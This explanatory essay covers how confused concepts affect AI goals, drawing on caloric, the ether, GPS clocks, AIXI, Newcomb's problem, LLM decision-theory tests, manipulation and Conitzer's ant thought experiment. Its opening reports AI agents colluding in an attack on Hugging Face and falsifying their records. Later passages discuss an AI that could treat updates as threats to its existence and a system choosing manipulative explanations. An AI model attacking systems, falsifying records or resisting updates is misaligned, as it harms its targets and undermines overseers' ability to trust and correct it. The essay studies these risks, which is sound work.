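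The records are also imperfect. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. There were too many records for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

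Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's reasoning might not show why it acted. A model trained on many stories about hackers might ask whether an attack is ethical because characters in those stories often ask this, and the question might have no effect on its decision. Likewise, the agent that wrote that its peers were already taking part might have continued even if they had not been, because training had rewarded persistence. But the agent that proposed the vetoed email cited the veto when it dropped the idea, which suggests that moral reasoning sometimes affected agents' actions.

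Researchers could investigate this by running the same situation many times, with and without other agents, or by changing the model's internal representation of wrongdoing, as researchers did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do these things with the research model responsible for most of the attack because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

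## Cases where a confused picture of the world did or did not matter in practice

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about the scorer and would have found this out by submitting the answers they could already work out. Experience can correct an error like this because it changes what a system predicts, but some confusions don't change any predictions. For example, two nurses may disagree about whether a patient in a permanent coma is still a person but make the same predictions about the patient's pulse, breathing and chances of waking.

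No measurement will settle the nurses' disagreement, and it makes no difference in most of their work. It matters if one of them wants above all to keep people alive, because she can't act on that goal until she decides whether the patient is a person. A confusion that doesn't change someone's predictions can usually affect their actions only through what they want.

### Caloric and the ether

In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on the efficiency of heat engines. He thought of heat as caloric, an indestructible fluid that drives an engine by flowing from a hot body to a cold one, much as falling water drives a mill. A reversible engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Carnot argued that no engine could be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. A more efficient engine could drive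 the reversible one backwards, returning all the caloric to the hot body with work left over, which would be perpetual motion.

Caloric doesn't exist, but Carnot's conclusion was right. In modern terms, the largest share of its heat that an engine can turn into work is:

efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero, so an engine running between 450 and 300 kelvin (about 177 °C and 27 °C) can turn at most a third of its heat into work.

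Caloric did lead Carnot to one false prediction. If heat is indestructible, all the heat that leaves the boiler must reach the condenser, but in fact some of it becomes work. An engine of his day might have turned only 5% of its heat into work, and the rest reached the condenser or leaked away, so the shortfall was easy to miss. In the 1840s, James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, and physicists soon gave up caloric. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) kept Carnot's conclusion and rebuilt the argument on the principle that heat doesn't flow from cold to hot by itself.

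Augustin-Jean Fresnel, working at about the same time as Carnot, treated light as vibrations in the ether, an elastic substance that supposedly filled all space. From this he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. When light in air strikes glass head-on, the equations give:

reflected share = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

Here n measures how much the glass slows light. Ordinary glass has an n of about 1.5, so it reflects 4% of the light. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism yields the same equations, with electric and magnetic fields in place of the moving ether. Physicists dropped the ether in the early twentieth century but kept the equations.

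The philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like these in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) to argue that a theory's success doesn't show that the things it describes exist. Caloric and the ether were both central to successful theories, and neither exists. John Worrall replied in *Structural Realism* (1989) that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, meaning the relations his equations describe. Worrall conceded that equations rarely survive a scientific revolution unchanged. More often they survive as approximations, as Newton's laws do for objects moving much more slowly than light.

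Laudan's examples count against the argument's second step, that accurate prediction requires concepts that match the world. A capable AI might predict very well using concepts of things that don't exist, much as the network predicted orbits without Newton's law. Worrall's reply saves a weaker version, in which we can expect the AI to get the relations between things right. That is enough for designing engines and lenses, but not for a goal that concerns the things themselves. For example, an AI whose goal was to keep the ether calm could predict the behavior of light perfectly even though there is no ether to protect.

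Satellite navigation shows how quickly experience can expose a wrong picture when the error affects a measurement people rely on. A receiver finds its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites, so the satellites need accurate clocks. According to the theory of relativity, a satellite's speed makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds a day, while the weaker gravity at its altitude makes the clock gain about 45. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in the remaining 38 microseconds, and each measured distance would drift by that much every day if engineers ignored relativity. (Positions would drift more slowly, because a receiver can cancel an error that all the satellites share.)

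Some of the people working on GPS doubted that relativity would make satellite clocks run faster than clocks on the ground. After the launch of a test satellite in 1977, engineers let its clock run without a correction for about 20 days. The clock ran fast by an amount within 1% of the prediction, so they switched the correction on. They could decide this by measuring how fast the clock ran, without agreeing about what space and time are.

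### People whose picture of the world changed

Students who learn quantum mechanics discover that the world is far stranger than it looks, but they don't usually change their friends or their taste in music. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) suggests why, using the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and has a simple model of coins, sofas and people. A prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function still takes a list of household objects as input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

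Dai thinks people avoid this because they never make the switch. In daily life, they still divide the world into themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and they treat pain as a label attached to a person. They use physics formulas only where these help. A surgeon can therefore learn that patients consist of particles without having to say which particle movements are painful.

He doubts that this will keep working if people can someday copy their minds or merge into groups. Someone who believes that everyone's vote should count equally can easily apply this to neighbours with one body each. But if a neighbour makes a million copies of himself, that person has to decide whether the neighbour now has a million votes, and even a complete physical description of the copies would not settle the question.

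Losing a religion may affect people's goals more than learning physics does. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis, because the believer's aims can suddenly become obsolete. Dai disagrees, pointing out that a world of gods, people and matter is very similar to a world of people and matter, especially compared with a world of particles.

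A commenter's argument shows why such a small change might still have large effects. Suppose a believer puts pleasing God before everything else, so that other wishes count only when God is indifferent. Those wishes will have had almost no influence on the believer's choices. If the believer then loses faith, they become the only basis for those choices, though they may be poorly developed. The size of a change in someone's ontology is therefore a bad guide to how much their goals will change, which depends on how much those goals relied on the part that disappeared.

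Another commenter distinguishes things that turn out not to be fundamental from things that turn out not to exist. Apples aren't fundamental, since they consist of atoms, but people who learn this still eat apples. Souls are a harder case. Suppose an eighteenth-century altruist wants to protect every creature with a soul, and asks whether animals have souls to decide whether to eat meat. If she becomes convinced that nothing has a soul, her goal no longer gives her a reason to spare animals or people.

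It might be more helpful to tell her that pigs can suffer. This answers her question if by "soul" she meant whatever makes it possible to wrong a creature. But if she meant the part of a person that survives death, we have replaced her goal with one of ours. A language model would know what people in her time believed about souls, but as with the villagers who wanted to please their ancestors' ghosts, that knowledge wouldn't determine which new goal she would accept.

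The concept of suffering that we use instead may not hold up either. Nobody has a settled account of what suffering is, and an AI that understood minds better might find our instructions about it as awkward as we find her instructions about souls.

Some people keep most of their goals after such a change. One of Dai's commenters became depressed after concluding that the universe has no meaning. After about two weeks, he settled on a new explanation of why he cares about things, which is simply that he is made that way, and went back to enjoying life.

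### An agent that leaves itself out of the world

AIXI, the idealised agent from the diamond problem, is confused about its own place in the world. It extends Solomonoff's learner to an agent that acts. It considers programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In this picture, the agent exchanges signals with the world but does its thinking outside it. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the programs it considers can contain a copy of it.

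Suppose engineers built a hospital robot that closely approximated AIXI. It has watched strong magnets ruin other machines' electronics, and it correctly predicts that an MRI scanner would ruin the processor in its own chest. But it doesn't believe that the processor produces its choices, so it might expect to keep choosing actions after its camera goes dark and its arms stop. In the best-known version of this problem, the agent drops an anvil on its own head out of curiosity.

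The robot's mistake is about what will happen, so experience could in principle correct it. Minor damage could teach it some caution, for example if overheating made its arms slow. But it can't learn from the decisive experience, fatal damage, because it receives no observations afterwards.

AIXI can nevertheless represent something like its own death, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), interpret the probability AIXI gives to this as its estimate of the chance that it will die. After death, every reward is zero. An AIXI whose rewards range from 1 to 3 will therefore try hard to stay alive. If we subtract 4 from every reward, they range from −3 to −1, and the agent prefers to die. The subtraction would make no difference to an agent that can't die. They also prove that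 AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives, which is reasonable for many agents but dangerous for one that has survived only because it hasn't met the scanner yet.

Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about computers and correctly represent themselves as running on them. Some agents at OpenAI deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Doing so would make little sense to an agent that thought it existed outside the machine.

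Language models may pick up people's confusions about the self. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, argues that an AI need not identify with a single running instance, but might do so because people are shaping AI minds to resemble their own. Whether this matters depends on the AI's goals. If a medical AI's only goal is for patients to recover, it can hold any view of what it is. If it also has the goal of continuing to exist, it may accept a software update or treat it as a threat to its life, depending on what it thinks it is.

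### Newcomb's problem

Sometimes two agents want the same thing and make the same predictions but still act differently. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it, an agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box with either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

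Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box brings $990,000 on average:

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Taking both boxes brings $11,000:

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. The choice can't change what is already in the box, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever is there. Supporters of both theories expect people who take one box to end up richer but disagree about how to choose, so no experiment will make them agree.

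AI systems may often face choices of this kind because they interact with copies of themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) wrote questions to find out how language models reason about these choices. Some questions have undisputed answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and others are about which choice is right. The models' views varied widely, but models that did better on the undisputed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

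The trend may not be towards evidential theory in particular. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, relays the objection that the questions were designed to separate only two theories. Under a third, functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. This theory agrees with evidential theory in Newcomb's problem. One of the people behind the test confirmed in the comments that functional and evidential theory agree on almost all its questions, so the trend is consistent with either.

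A follow-up count in the same discussion gives little support to the idea that Opus 4.7 simply follows functional theory. Excluding questions that also depended on other attitudes, Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer on 17 questions, and functional theory would also have given the evidential answer on 13 of them. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 answers that it doesn't endorse evidential theory.

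The models may agree because they learned from similar discussions of these problems, many written by people who favour taking one box. Nothing in their training reveals which theory is right, so the trend also doesn't show that more capable models are discovering the right one.

AI systems' views about decision theory could still affect what they do. Suppose two hospitals' systems must each decide, without communicating, whether to share spare equipment. If both share, each hospital can treat three extra patients. If neither shares, each can treat two. If only one shares, that hospital can treat none and the other can treat five. A system that follows causal decision theory will keep its equipment, because its own hospital can then treat more patients whatever the other system does. If both systems follow this theory, each hospital will treat two extra patients, when it could have treated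 three if both had shared.

Suppose that each system expects the other to make the same choice with probability b, and otherwise to keep its equipment. Sharing brings 3b patients on average and keeping brings 2, so a system that follows evidential theory will share if b is above two thirds. Kundu and colleagues found a similar pattern when nine language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of this kind. Eight of the nine almost never cooperated when the instructions didn't mention how similar the other player was. The researchers then gave the models a similarity score from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

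The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini did not cooperate even at a score of 100%, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as causal theory recommends. GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the differences between the models are too large to be due to chance.

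Some models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also cooperated in response to scores based on random noise. This is a factual mistake that a model could learn to avoid by playing repeatedly against real opponents. But even a model that knew everything about its opponents would still have to choose between the decision theories. People also don't always want similar AIs to cooperate, and the agents that helped one another attack Hugging Face are an example.

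### Deciding how old concepts apply to new cases

Learning facts also doesn't settle how to extend a concept to a situation that nobody had in mind when they learned it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that philosophy is largely the practice of extending concepts in this way. A philosopher proposes a principle, tests it on unusual cases, and revises either the principle or their judgments about the cases until the two fit together. An AI will have to do something similar whenever it applies its instructions in circumstances outside its training.

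Carlsmith asks, as an example, whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to this case, and different values, or different ways of reflecting on the same values, may lead to different answers. We could still care a great deal that an AI uses our method. He therefore asks for AIs that do "human-like" philosophy, without assuming that every intelligent mind would reason about ethics the same way.

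He rejects the stronger claim that nobody can make AI safe without first solving the great problems of philosophy. An AI doesn't need to know what a person is to realise that its makers don't want it to kill everyone. When it is unsure, it can often ask. Borderline cases tend to matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that raise the doubt also make the pattern less like the things they wanted to protect.

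Carlsmith argues that a concept has to withstand only as much optimisation as the AI will apply to it. Suppose a health system's concept of "harmless" is wrong about one treatment plan in 1,000, and the system rates those mistaken plans above all the others. If it compares 10 plans, the chance that it picks a mistaken one is about 1%. With the same concept, the chance rises to 63% if it compares 1,000 plans, and to almost 100% if it compares 10,000. Carlsmith adds that an AI might use a concept such as honesty to limit its behaviour without trying to be as honest as possible, in which case the concept would have to withstand less optimisation.

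His main example of a confusion with very high stakes is manipulation. A highly capable system will know many ways to influence people, including some that nobody has thought of. A health system, for example, could explain an operation in thousands of true ways and choose the one that persuades the most patients to agree. People might disagree about whether this is manipulation, and asking the patients wouldn't settle it, because the explanation that persuaded them to agree may also have persuaded them that it was fair.

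Carlsmith thinks that a superintelligence would know how people would extend the concept of manipulation, and that the difficulty is making it act on this knowledge. Training it to do so is hard because no event shows that a moral view was wrong. Researchers can observe that people have come to agree about a moral view, but this is weaker evidence. They also can't put the problem off until advanced AI can help, because that AI might already be able to manipulate them.

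### The ants' instructions

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers what would happen if the gap between our concepts and an AI's were much larger. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. In his stories, the humans do what the ants want as the ants understand it, and the ants have concepts of food, bridges and predators but not of infection or outer space.

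In one story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters to kill. The ants would be horrified, but nobody can explain to them what the humans are doing. Safer instructions cause other problems. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise discover that a fungus is killing the colonies. They can lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

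Giving the humans more freedom doesn't solve the problem. When they may do anything except alter the ant hill, they colonise the galaxy to protect the ants on a single planet, and those ants never learn that other planets exist. In the last story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of them off at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. If the council abandons the question and maximises the ants' pleasure instead, it is following its own idea of what is good for them.

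Conitzer considers the reply that people, unlike ants, have language and science and could understand a superintelligence's plans with enough help. He finds this more plausible than the idea that AI will hardly surpass us, but he sees no reason to be confident that people can understand everything important. He notes that after a century, people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. The grandmasters' success in learning new concepts from AlphaZero is some evidence for the reply, though the researchers had chosen concepts that could be taught.

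Conitzer suggests that aligning such an AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. Carlsmith would answer that nobody has to write instructions for the whole future at once, because AIs that follow limited instructions can help people with the next steps, as long as they don't manipulate them. The two positions are fairly close, since Conitzer allows that partial solutions may be good enough, much as computer scientists find workable answers to problems they can't solve perfectly. He also thinks many current methods may suit systems less extreme than the one he describes. But Carlsmith's plan depends on people being able to judge each step, which the ants couldn't have done even for the first step.

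### When usefulness is a good enough test

Pragmatists, who follow philosophers such as William James and Charles Peirce, judge a concept by what it enables people to predict, measure, build or explain. When a question is puzzling, they ask what would count as an answer, then look for a nearby question that someone can investigate. For example, when people disagree about whether language models have world models, one may mean that a probe can recover the state of a game board, and another that the directions a network gives imply a coherent map. Each of these questions has an answer, and the answers needn't conflict.

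This approach works well for engines and satellite clocks. Caloric was a useful concept until measurements contradicted it, and people could replace it without losing anything they valued, because nobody wanted caloric for its own sake. But the altruist did want to protect souls. To judge a replacement by its usefulness, she would first have to say what it should be useful for, and the discovery had put that in doubt. So a confusion that changes no predictions is harmless unless an agent's goal or, as in Newcomb's problem, its method of choosing depends on the disputed concept.

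A goal can rest on a confused concept for centuries without trouble if every rival version of the concept leads to the same actions. People could believe in equal votes without deciding what a person is, because every voter had one body. Rival versions lead to different actions when the options are unfamiliar, such as copying a mind or, for an ant, leaving the planet. Strong optimisation makes this more likely, because a system that searches thousands of plans will find cases where the versions differ that a person choosing among ten would probably never meet.

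Feedback determines how long a mistake can last. Engineers saw the effect of relativity on the test satellite's clock within weeks, but AIXI gets no observations after it destroys its processor, and patients may never learn that a system manipulated them. A lack of feedback alone can make a factual error dangerous, even when the goal is clear. When the dispute is about what to value, feedback helps only if people can recognise a bad result.

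A health service could safely leave its AI system confused about whether viruses are alive, because the answer doesn't affect the system's forecasts or treatments and nobody has asked it to protect living things in general. Confusion about consent would be far more dangerous in a system that designs new consent requests, tests thousands of them and counts every signature as a success.
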